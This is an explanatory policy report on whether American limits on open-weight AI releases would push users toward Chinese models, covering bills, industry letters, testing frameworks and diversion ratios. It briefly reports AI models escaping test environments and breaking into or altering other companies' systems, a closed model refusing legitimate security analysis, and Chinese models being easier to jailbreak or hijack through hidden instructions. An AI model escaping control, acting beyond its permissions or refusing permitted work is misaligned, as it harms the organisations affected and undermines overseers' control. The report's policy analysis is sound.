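# Would restricting American open-weight AI models drive users to Chinese ones?

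## Open-weight models, release restrictions and the claim being tested

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. Anyone can download the weights, run the model and change it. Examples include Meta's Llama models from the United States, and Alibaba's Qwen models and those of the start-up DeepSeek from China. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay with the developer or a host it licenses, and users send requests to the model over the internet.

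Since 2024, American lawmakers have proposed several measures that could limit which model weights American companies publish, mainly because they fear that criminals or foreign militaries would use them. Opponents argue that users who could not get American open-weight models would switch to Chinese ones (the substitution claim), and that because the Chinese models are less safe, the restrictions would do more harm than good. Nobody has yet tried such a restriction, so the evidence on either side is indirect.

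### Ways of running a model

AI models vary in how open they are. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), places them on a gradient from fully closed to free to download under various licences. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* puts open-source models at the most open end of its spectrum, with developers disclosing the training data and code as well as the weights. Few developers disclose that much, and some restrict how even the weights can be used. Alibaba limited two sizes of its 2024 Qwen 2.5 model to research, then released Qwen3 in 2025 under a licence that allows almost any use.

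A user who wants full independence copies the weight files to their own machine and runs the model there. The prompts stay on that machine, and the developer does not learn that anyone is using the model. Hardware is the obstacle. Some open-weight models fit on a personal device, but others need specialised equipment (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

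Firms without that equipment can use a host, a company that has downloaded the weights and runs the model on its own servers. Hosts such as Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks charge by the token, a short chunk of text. Because any company with servers can offer the same weights, competition pushes the price toward the cost of the computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. The host handles the prompts instead of the developer, so a firm can use a Chinese model without using a Chinese service. Airbnb uses Qwen for its customer-service agent, and the company said in a statement in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved providers based in the United States.

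The developer of a closed service can filter requests, alter the model or withdraw it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. Access returned on 1 July. Meta could not switch off a Llama model that people have already copied.

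Users who have a model's weights can also fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on their own data. The result is called a derivative, a new model built on a published base. Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor coding tool, made its own coding model this way from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A firm that has built a derivative would have to repeat the training on any new base, so switching models is harder for it than for a firm that only sends prompts to a host.

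### Who uses open-weight models, and why

Meinhardt and colleagues describe users ranging from "bedroom tinkerers" to large global firms. They write that people adopted DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models because the models were free to use and adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many jobs, though not the best at everything. A Microsoft (2026) letter in favour of open weights stresses the value of controlling the technology one depends on. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* finds preliminary reasons to think that a varied supply of open models would help the American military.

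Two committees of the House of Representatives gathered documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere for a November 2026 report, which Uren (2026) summarises in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. All three companies choose models on performance, cost, latency (the wait for an answer) and flexibility. Cost was a large part of the appeal of Chinese models, because American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through a paid interface. The committees did not estimate the cost of running an open-weight model on a firm's own machines, so this figure applies only to use through a paid interface.

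Users with these different motives would respond differently if an American model disappeared. Someone who chose it for the price would look for the next cheapest model that does the job. Someone who needs to fine-tune needs weights, and by Hedlin's count most of the capable open-weight models available now are Chinese. A hospital that wants to keep records on its own servers also needs weights, but an older American model might serve it well enough for years.

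### Forms a restriction could take

A release restriction is any rule that bans or delays the publication of a model's weights, or requires a license or sets other conditions for it. Even an outright ban need not remove the model from the market, because the developer can still sell access to it as a closed service. Users would lose the ability to download the model and do anything that requires a downloaded copy, but that would not matter to some of them.

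A licensing rule would require permission before release, usually only for models above a threshold of capability or training computing power. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points to aircraft type certification, staged drug approval and accident prevention at nuclear plants as existing US templates. It also warns of lawsuits, and argues that the First Amendment, which protects speech, probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but would build speech protections into any licensing scheme either way.

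Who loses anything depends on where the threshold is set. A rule that covers only the most capable models will not affect a firm that sorts customer emails with a small model, but a lower threshold will also cover the cheap, good-enough models that most of the motives above concern.

Testing before release is a milder condition. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, in which a risk assessment decides how freely a developer may release a model. For open weights, the assessment has to cover what the model can do without its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests, because users can easily remove them. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* adds that nobody can undo the resulting risks.

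Liability rules allow a developer to release a model but make the developer pay for certain harms that follow, so a cautious company may decide not to publish. California's Senate Bill 1047, which CSIS lists among the proposals to limit open models, took this approach. It would have let the state's attorney general sue developers of very large models for breaching its safety duties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The effect of such a rule is hard to measure because there is no record of a refusal when a company quietly withholds a model.

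### From the ENFORCE Act to the bills of 2026

The ENFORCE Act, a 2024 federal bill, could have led to export controls that stopped American developers from releasing open-weight models altogether. That November, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, had used a Llama model for military purposes. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the bill was necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands." Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* already made the substitution claim in reply, arguing that limits on American open models would hand much of the world market to America's adversaries. The bill did not become law.

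In January 2025 the Commerce Department's export-control office placed controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It excluded published weights because officials judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of open release outweighed the risks. They also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would have a motive to steal it. The department began withdrawing the whole rule that May.

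The argument returned in the summer of 2026. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* describes a dispute among officials and technology companies over whether developers may publish the weights of their most advanced models. It argues against a "proposal to restrict" American releases but doesn't name a bill. The bills that the press has described since July would regulate powerful models in general, and according to those reports, none singles out open weights for a ban.

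The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July with Scott Franklin and others. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports duties that rise with the size of the developer. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a partisan but section-by-section commentary, gives the thresholds. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also need continuing assessment by verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. The government could impose emergency restrictions if a catastrophic risk were imminent. A company of Meta's size would presumably meet both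 thresholds, while a start-up that publishes weights would not. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and saw a chance of a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Other proposals differ mainly in who may stop a model. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants to require government review of the most advanced models. A bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it deems capable of catastrophic harm (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). Under a draft that Anthropic circulated in October, only a federal judge could block a release or deployment, and only if the model was about to cause a catastrophe, defined as over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries (Business Today, *Anthropic quietly pitches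 draft bill*). There is also a Senate draft by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*).

A power to halt deployment works on a closed model at any time, but on an open-weight model it works fully only before the weights are published. After that, an order can bind American hosts but cannot reach copies on private machines. If any of these bills restricts open releases, it will do so by holding back weights before publication. The Trump administration has considered requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, without restricting that use.

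### The claim as a chain of four premises

Opponents of restriction usually make their case in one sentence containing four claims, any one of which could be false while the others are true.

1. Users would lose a model they want. An American developer would have published it, people would have adopted it, and the restriction stops it.
2. Those users would choose a Chinese model over the alternatives, which include a closed American service, an open-weight model from another country, older American weights, or no model at all.
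3. The Chinese model would be less safe than the American one they would otherwise have used.
4. The added harm would exceed the harm that the restriction prevents.

A restriction would affect only future models, because published weights cannot be recalled. Copies of Llama already in use would keep working, so the loss to users would be smaller at first and grow as those models fell behind newer ones. Users would lose nothing if American companies were not going to release new open models anyway. The Manhattan Institute calls American open releases voluntary, one-off events that developers cannot plan around, and notes that the leading laboratories do not open even their older models.

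Economists who study mergers have a measure for the choice among alternatives. The diversion ratio is the share of users who, on losing one product, move to a particular other one. Here is an example with invented numbers:

If a rule blocks an American open-weight model that 1,000 firms would have adopted, and 300 of them adopt a Chinese model instead, the diversion ratio to Chinese models is 300 ÷ 1,000, or 30%.

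The other 700 might pay for a closed American service or stay with what they have. The ratio differs from market share. Chinese models could process most of the text on a hosting platform and still attract few of the firms that had been waiting for an American release, since those firms may have been waiting because they did not want a Chinese model.

The supply of Chinese models is not guaranteed either. On 16 October 2026 China's government proposed export controls on the weights of its largest models, including those with at least 2 trillion parameters that were trained on what it classes as important data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models of that size. The draft exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and promises an easier process for open-source exports,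 such as automatic licences. The comment period closed on 15 November. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters of the listed technologies must register even before the rules are final. The draft could slow the release of the most capable Chinese weights, but it does not affect those that people have already downloaded.

"Less safe" can mean several things. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which Chinese models were easier to jailbreak (persuade to answer requests they should refuse) and easier to turn against their users through instructions hidden in the material they read. Some also wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. The August essay in Just Security is concerned with the influence a country gains when the world builds on its models, which could cause harm even if the Chinese models behaved well. Testing the safety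 premise itself requires comparing Chinese models with the American open-weight model that the rule would have blocked. Comparing them with a closed American model is of little use, because anyone who holds the weights of an American model can remove its safeguards too.

The last premise weighs one quantity against another. A rough way to write the added harm is

> users who lose the model × diversion ratio × extra harm for each user who switches.

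A restriction's benefit also depends on how many users switch. If the purpose is to keep a dangerous capability from criminals, the rule achieves little when they can download an equally capable Chinese model. A high diversion ratio therefore increases a restriction's harm and reduces its benefit. The ratio may be higher for criminals than for legitimate users, though, because a business such as a bank may refuse to use a Chinese model on principle. *Geopolitical Considerations*, from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, warns that either restricting American weights or leaving them widely available could have unpredictable effects abroad, and could lead some states to restrict open systems themselves.

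## The argument that restriction would hand users to China

In July 2026 the press reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models and was free to download. On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking Washington not to restrict open models.

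The signatories write mostly about benefits at home. Open weights let a hospital or a start-up use advanced AI without training a model or paying top prices for routine work, and customers keep control of their data. The companies concede that a developer loses control of weights after publishing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban because they think defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also opposes a ban but disputes this point. In a blog post quoted by Techdirt, a technology-policy site, he wrote that broad access seemed at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

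The letter doesn't mention China. The signatories come closest to the substitution claim when they warn against "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas." Developers moving abroad would be a different loss from users adopting Chinese models, and the signatories don't explain how one leads to the other. Other opponents of restriction have explained this in essays and opinion pieces.

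### Who signed the letter

Nvidia published the first version of the letter with 25 signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August, and a later copy lists about 270. Google and OpenAI signed within days although they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign.

Many of the signatories earn money from open models. Mistral, Reflection and Poolside develop them, and Brookings says such firms' sources of revenue include adapting a model for a particular customer and running it on the customer's behalf. Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks, which host open models, signed too. Nvidia sells the chips. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that users of open models could become Nvidia's main customers if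 OpenAI and Anthropic move to their own chips.

Other signatories build products on models they did not make. One is Replit, which sells a platform for creating software. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Kimi K3 had been "pretty exceptional" at design in early tests, and that he welcomed the pressure Chinese models put on prices. DoorDash, one of the three companies whose choice of models the House committees examined, also signed.

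Most of these businesses gain from open models wherever the models come from. A host can charge for running Qwen as easily as for running Llama, and Nvidia's chips run both. The letter is good evidence that American companies want open weights, but little evidence of whether they would regret having to use Chinese ones. Forlini doubts that any of the companies is arguing mainly from principle. Their interests don't make the argument wrong, though. A company like Replit knows better than most what it would do without American open models.

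### Why users need an open model

Just Security's August essay argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the resources to train a leading model, and that many cannot afford to depend entirely on closed ones, so they will adapt an open model to their own languages and laws. Ben Brooks, who used to lead public policy at the AI developer Stability AI, and Michelle Fang of the chip company Cerebras stress privacy and the saving on continuing fees as further reasons to use open models. They made this case in The Hill's *US leadership in AI requires open-source diplomacy*, written shortly before Donald Trump took office in January 2025.

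Brookings notes that speed matters too, because a search-and-rescue drone cannot wait for an answer from a distant server. Stanford HAI, which does not sell models, also puts openness near the top of the factors developers weigh, alongside performance.

Closed models also refuse some legitimate work. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models. According to Brookings, Hugging Face's investigators first tried Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the task because their safeguards treated analysing an attack the same as launching one. The investigators made progress with an open-weight model, Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2, which was developed by the Chinese company Z.ai.

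Brookings uses the episode to show that open models can improve security. It also shows an American company that needed an open model choosing one of Chinese origin. However, a single emergency cannot show what share of users would switch to Chinese models if American ones were restricted. The episode also complicates the case made by opponents of restriction, because if a Chinese model served Hugging Face well, other users who switch to one may not lose much.

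These reasons show that many users need an open model, but not that they need the newest one. The letter's own signatories recommend matching "the right model to the right job" and saving the most capable models for the hardest problems.

### Why the best model would win, and what a delay would cost

The second step in the argument is that users choose the best open model available, whoever made it. Brookings predicts that people around the world will "adopt the best models, regardless of their country of origin" unless trade barriers stop them. Brooks and Fang argue that restrictions on American open models would leave a gap for Chinese laboratories to fill. When they wrote, they already counted Qwen, DeepSeek and Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, among the most capable and popular open models.

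Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued for open models since before Chinese ones caught up. In March 2024, Meta (2024) told NTIA that if developers around the world built on American technology, the United States could "embed our innovation and values" in AI. Zuckerberg wrote in a blog post that year that open source would stop a few companies from holding all the power. According to Fortune (2025), he also left open the possibility of withholding a model, saying on a podcast that a large change in capabilities might make one unsafe to release. In November 2024, Meta's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) presented Llama as a way to establish American standards in a global race.

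By August 2026 Meta was trying to catch up. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that the company had spent a year mixing open releases with closed ones, and that its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August, Zuckerberg argues that a lead disappears quickly because rivals copy new techniques within months. He also writes that people always want the most advanced model, or the most advanced one at a given price. He therefore considers a lead of even two months very valuable, and thinks a policy that delayed American releases by one month could put American leadership at risk.

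He concedes that taking longer to reduce new risks might be safer if American laboratories were more than a few months ahead. But he objects to a fixed review period for every model. Instead, he wants laboratories to give the government unfinished versions during training, so that officials can prepare without delaying the public release. The open models he wants to protect may not have faced such a review anyway. A Reuters report carried by 93.5 The Lloyd cites two unnamed sources who said the Trump administration had told developers it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests.

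Zuckerberg's explanation for why American open models lag also weakens the substitution claim. He says foreign laboratories are ahead because American ones face more limits on their training data. If he is right, Chinese open models gained their advantage with no release restriction in place, and keeping releases legal would not remove it. Meta also reduced the supply of American open models by choosing to keep models closed. The first premise of the substitution claim is that the developer would have published the model without the rule.

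On the day the essay came out, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a set of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop. Nolan reports that Meta also plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. A restriction that blocked that release would take away weights that users could otherwise expect to get. It is less certain that Meta would keep publishing its best models. Nolan suggests that the return to open releases may be partly an attempt to regain momentum, and that it gives Meta a political argument for government support.

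### Why users might not come back

Opponents of restriction also argue that developers tend to stay with the model they choose, so those who move to Chinese models may not return when better American ones appear. Techdirt compares open models with Linux, the free operating system that became internet infrastructure because developers built so much on it. The site expects the same to happen with whichever open model a generation of developers adopts, and concludes that restrictions would guarantee that this infrastructure is not American.

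Just Security points to derivatives for the same reason. Developers have made more than 200,000 of them from Qwen. Each one took work on a particular base model, and others may build on that work. Brookings describes another layer, the harness, which is the software that gives a model tools and directs its work on a task. Anyone can write a harness for an open model. A developer who has tuned one to Qwen has to adjust and retest it before moving to Llama.

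The long-term effect of a delay depends heavily on how many firms stay with the Chinese models they adopt in the meantime. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule delays American open models by a year, and 400 firms that would have built on an American model use a Chinese one instead. If three-quarters of them stay with it after the American models arrive, the delay has moved 300 firms to Chinese models for the long term. If only a tenth stay, it has moved 40.

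How many users would stay depends on what they had built. The comparison with Linux fits a firm with a derivative model much better than a firm that only sends prompts to a host, because the first firm would have to train again if it switched.

The letter's signatories make the opposite argument about lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a supplier. They say open weights protect customers from becoming "locked into a single provider." Both claims can be true. A firm with a copy of the weights is protected if the developer raises its prices or withdraws the model, but the work the firm has put into that model still makes it harder to switch to another.

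Lasting defaults are harder to reconcile with Zuckerberg's picture of users who always move to the most advanced model. If users switch that readily, the United States loses about a month of use for each month of delay. If they rarely switch, those already on Llama would mostly stay there after a restriction. The argument works best for new projects, which have no earlier work to protect. Their developers would choose the best model available at the time and then find it hard to switch. Since a restriction affects only future models, the United States would mostly lose new projects, at least until the older American models became too weak to use.

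### What the supplier would control

The last step of the argument is that the country whose models people build on gains power over them. According to Just Security, that country would collect the profits and have lasting influence over security, technical standards and trust. Brooks and Fang write that Chinese law requires models to follow Communist Party doctrine, that Alibaba's models show signs of political censorship, and that such models could carry the Party's values into businesses and governments around the world.

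A developer cannot control copies of its model on other people's machines, so it influences users through what it put into the model during training and, if they want to upgrade, through what it puts into the next version. Techdirt, which opposes restrictions as firmly as Brooks and Fang do, thinks Chinese political influence should be less of a concern with open weights because people who run the models themselves can adjust them. But someone has to notice a problem before correcting it, and a small firm may never look for one. Influence over standards is harder to undo because it doesn't depend on any fault in the model. If most tools work best with Qwen, Alibaba's design choices affect even developers who have removed every trace of censorship from it.

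### Users in the United States and users elsewhere

The argument covers two groups of users. American firms have the widest choice of closed services from companies subject to American law, and many already pay for them. The government could also stop American companies from using Chinese models, as it was reportedly considering in July. Such a ban would mean fewer law-abiding American users switched to Chinese models, but Zuckerberg opposes one because it would leave Americans with worse AI.

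American law has much less control over what a university in Brazil or a ministry in Kenya downloads. Just Security, whose case is mainly about users like these, argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would shift the spread of open AI toward Chinese models. Brookings draws a comparison with electric vehicles. American tariffs amount to a ban on Chinese cars, and Brookings blames them for higher prices at home and faster Chinese dominance abroad. Because the tariffs target Chinese products, the comparison applies more directly to a ban on Chinese models than to limits on American ones, but it does illustrate how little a domestic rule can do about choices in other countries.

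Users abroad also have alternatives to Chinese models. Brooks and Fang themselves predict that if the United States retreats, some countries may invest in their own infrastructure and build "satisfactory" AI. They list Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Canada and France among the governments that have committed money to AI, including for developing open models. Every user who chose one of those models, or one from France's Mistral, would lower the diversion ratio to China.

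The harms also differ between the two groups. An American company that switched might end up with software that is easier to attack. If a foreign ministry switched, the United States would mainly lose influence. Safety tests can measure the first harm but not the second.

### What the argument must show

The argument holds only if a large share of the users displaced from American models would switch to Chinese ones. Popularity does not show this, and Just Security concedes that downloads alone do not translate into products, revenue or use inside companies. Better evidence would come from tracking what particular users did when a model they relied on became unavailable, or when a new American one was released. The share should be estimated separately for American and foreign users, and for firms that fine-tune models and firms that only send prompts.

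The argument also depends on the Chinese model being more harmful than the American open model it replaces. The July letter does not support this claim, since its signatories defend open weights in general and never say that Chinese ones are less safe. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek address part of the question.

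## The argument for rules that also cover Chinese models

Opponents of release restrictions assume that a rule would hold back American models while Chinese ones stayed available. Some supporters of stricter rules reply that such a rule would be badly written. If the rule also kept unsafe Chinese models off American servers, a firm that lost access to an American model could not simply rent a Chinese one.

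Supporters of rules that also cover Chinese models disagree about what those rules should be. Some would test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, American or foreign, and allow it on the US market only if it passed. Others would restrict Chinese models in particular, because of the companies that make them and the government those companies answer to. Both ideas gained attention within a few weeks in July and August 2026.

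### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. In Moonshot's own benchmark results, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable scored higher overall. K3 cost about half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CEPA, a think tank. *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI* (Weber and Renbarger, 2026) reports that demand was so heavy by 20 July that Moonshot stopped taking new customers.

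That day the news site Axios reported that K3 had revived attempts within the Trump administration to impose de facto bans on foreign open models. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) relayed the story in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The attempts went back to 2025. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) describes a draft idea for an executive order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department had also considered using its Entity List, which imposes licence requirements on dealings with named foreign organisations.

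On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that the government did not yet have detailed safety standards for American models.

The next day White House officials accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, alleged that Moonshot had used output from Fable 5 and had gained access to advanced American chips, partly through data centres in Thailand. Moonshot denied distilling K3 from any other model. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the distillation accusation technically weak and quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks Fable 5 appeared too late to have made a difference.

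In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made the broader charge that Moonshot and five other Chinese companies had distilled American models in campaigns going back to late 2024. This charge could be true even if Lambert is right about Fable 5.

Officials floated many responses in July, including a ban in government systems, warnings from financial regulators and an emergency declaration restricting transactions that involve Chinese models. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and used to work in the White House, described a quieter method in which every agency would issue informal guidance that made companies nervous about using Chinese models, without a ban. Weber and Renbarger could not tell whether Ball was predicting this or advocating it, while CEPA reads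 it as advocacy. David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI adviser, called it "completely unacceptable."

Companies responded with two letters. The Little Tech Association, a new group of start-ups, wrote to President Trump and other officials on 22 July. According to the Atlantic Council, Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and 178 others signed that letter. Nvidia and Microsoft published theirs two days later. Y Combinator signed both, and *Regulate, Don't Ban* treats them as one, but they ask for different things. The Microsoft-hosted letter defends open weights without mentioning China. The start-ups asked for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide," as quoted in HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*.

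Amodei published Anthropic's position on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. On 4 August officials met AI companies at the White House to present a voluntary testing framework, which Trump had ordered in June. Under the framework, a developer can give the government an advanced closed model for up to 30 days before release (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The framework leaves out open-weight models, both American and Chinese, but officials said they might add them later, according to people familiar with the meeting (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

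The framework can therefore delay closed American models but no open ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that this could help Chinese open-source companies. Nolan reports that some smaller American laboratories worry instead that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

By November the administration had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies, according to the Reuters report in Hindustan Times. Officials hoped the disclosure rule then under discussion would discourage the use of Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing.

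### Testing every capable model

In the July post on Anthropic's website, Amodei describes two dangers. The first is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful models than the United States has and uses them for war or repression. In his view, this danger does not depend on whether the models have open weights or whether American businesses use them. The second is that someone uses a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack. He thinks open weights make this worse, partly because developers cannot monitor how people use the model. But he argues that barring American businesses from Chinese models would not help, since attackers "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

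Amodei asks instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models. The administration has moved furthest on chips. In November the Commerce Department extended licence requirements for advanced chips to five more countries, including Thailand, to stop Chinese companies renting computing power there (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*). On testing, the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's position defensible in principle but notes how well it suits a well-funded laboratory.

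*Regulate, Don't Ban* describes how a testing rule would work. Either CAISI or an industry body under government supervision would test whether each model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or escape human control. A model that failed could not enter the American market, and one that passed could be removed if later tests found a flaw. China already requires foreign and domestic developers to submit models to its internet regulator before offering them to the public, although the regulator checks for forbidden content. The essay argues that companies with complaints about distillation should take them to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe intellectual property.

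MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the current exemption for open-weight models makes little sense, using Meta as an example. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, which would exempt it from government review under the August framework, even though nobody could recall the model after its release.

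If an American developer's open model fails a testing rule that covers only American models, a host can offer its customers Kimi K3 instead. If the rule covers all models, the host can offer K3 only if K3 has passed. Some customers would still end up with a Chinese model, but it would have met the same minimum standard on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The premise that the replacement is less safe would then mostly fail for those risks, though it could still be true of risks outside the test, such as political censorship or insecure code.

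It is hard to decide what to test, because users can strip an open model's safeguards. MacCarthy cites Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a stripped Chinese model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. That is a fair reply to those who think testing open models is pointless, but it doesn't settle whether to test a model as published or after stripping it. A dangerous model could pass if tested as published. If models were tested after stripping, the most capable open ones might all fail, whichever country they came from, and the test would amount to a ban on open weights at the frontier. Amodei hopes new training methods will make open models safer, and wants tests to show whether the added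 risk is real.

If the test did exclude the best open models, American firms would have to choose between closed services and weaker open models, some of them Chinese. Firms that need weights would have to use the weaker models. The rule would allow this by design, because it exempts weaker models on the ground that they are not dangerous.

Speed also matters, given Zuckerberg's warning about a one-month delay. American and British officials assessed K3 within days of its release. But according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security essay by a former State Department official, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week and the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, wants the department to publish an assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release.

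### Restricting Chinese models in particular

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* also begins with testing and argues that a rushed ban would fail. The government would publish test results, and NIST would turn them into voluntary standards for trustworthy models. Any model that met the standards would count as safe, wherever it came from. The paper predicts that no current Chinese model would come close to meeting them, partly because they would cover ideological alignment with a foreign adversary as well as jailbreaks and hidden instructions.

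The binding step would apply only to Chinese models. The Commerce Department has a programme for restricting communications technology from foreign adversaries, and could use it to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese services. It has imposed similar bans twice. In 2024 it banned the products of Kaspersky, an antivirus company, regardless of their quality, because Russian law could compel the company to help Russia's intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a category of products, connected-vehicle technology from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. A rule like the Kaspersky ban would name developers such as Moonshot, while one like the vehicle ban would use test results to define which models and uses it covered.

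Members of Congress have proposed limits too. The Atlantic Council notes that measures discussed in July, which could have barred access to Chinese open models altogether, echoed an earlier proposal by Senator Josh Hawley. The November report on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere is narrower. In its foreword, the chairmen of the two committees compare Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay for a $5 billion programme to remove it (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)).

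Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists the main recommendations, which are to ban Chinese models from government systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from buying them. The government has the most control in these areas, but even there its control is imperfect. The Department of Homeland Security has already excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies, yet Reuters found in September that a government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

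Restrictions by origin would lower the diversion ratio, because a covered firm could not switch to a Chinese model however well the model performed in tests. Combined with limits on American releases, they would also remove both main sources of new open weights. The proposals do not include that combination. The House committees want more American open models, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill that would promote them while publicising the risks of Chinese ones.

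*Regulate, Don't Ban* argues that calling Chinese open models too risky and American ones acceptable disguises protectionism as safety. Writing for the Atlantic Council, JP Schnapper-Casteras asks how a ban would treat an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, a start-up's improved version of one, or a derivative hosted in Europe. He is a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in AI, so he has an interest in the answer, but a ban would have to cover these cases anyway. A universal test avoids some of these questions because it measures what a model can do. It would still need a policy on derivatives, since further training can change a model that has already passed.

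### What American start-ups would lose

The signatories of the 22 July letter call a loss of access "a tax on intelligence," because their costs would rise while foreign competitors could still use every model. They cite a survey in which nearly half of the founders used open-weight models to power their products. The survey counted open models from all countries, so it doesn't show how many companies rely on Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same, which suggests that many do.

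Suhail Doshi, founder of the start-up Particle, predicted that "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die" under a ban on Chinese models, and that the rest would have to pay Anthropic (The Next Web). Doshi has an obvious interest and gives no count to support the figure. Still, Doshi expects start-ups that lose Chinese models to buy a closed American service. A rule covering both countries' open models might have the same effect, diverting few start-ups to Chinese models but greatly raising their bills. Companies that have built their own models from open ones, such as Anysphere, would also have to pay for retraining.

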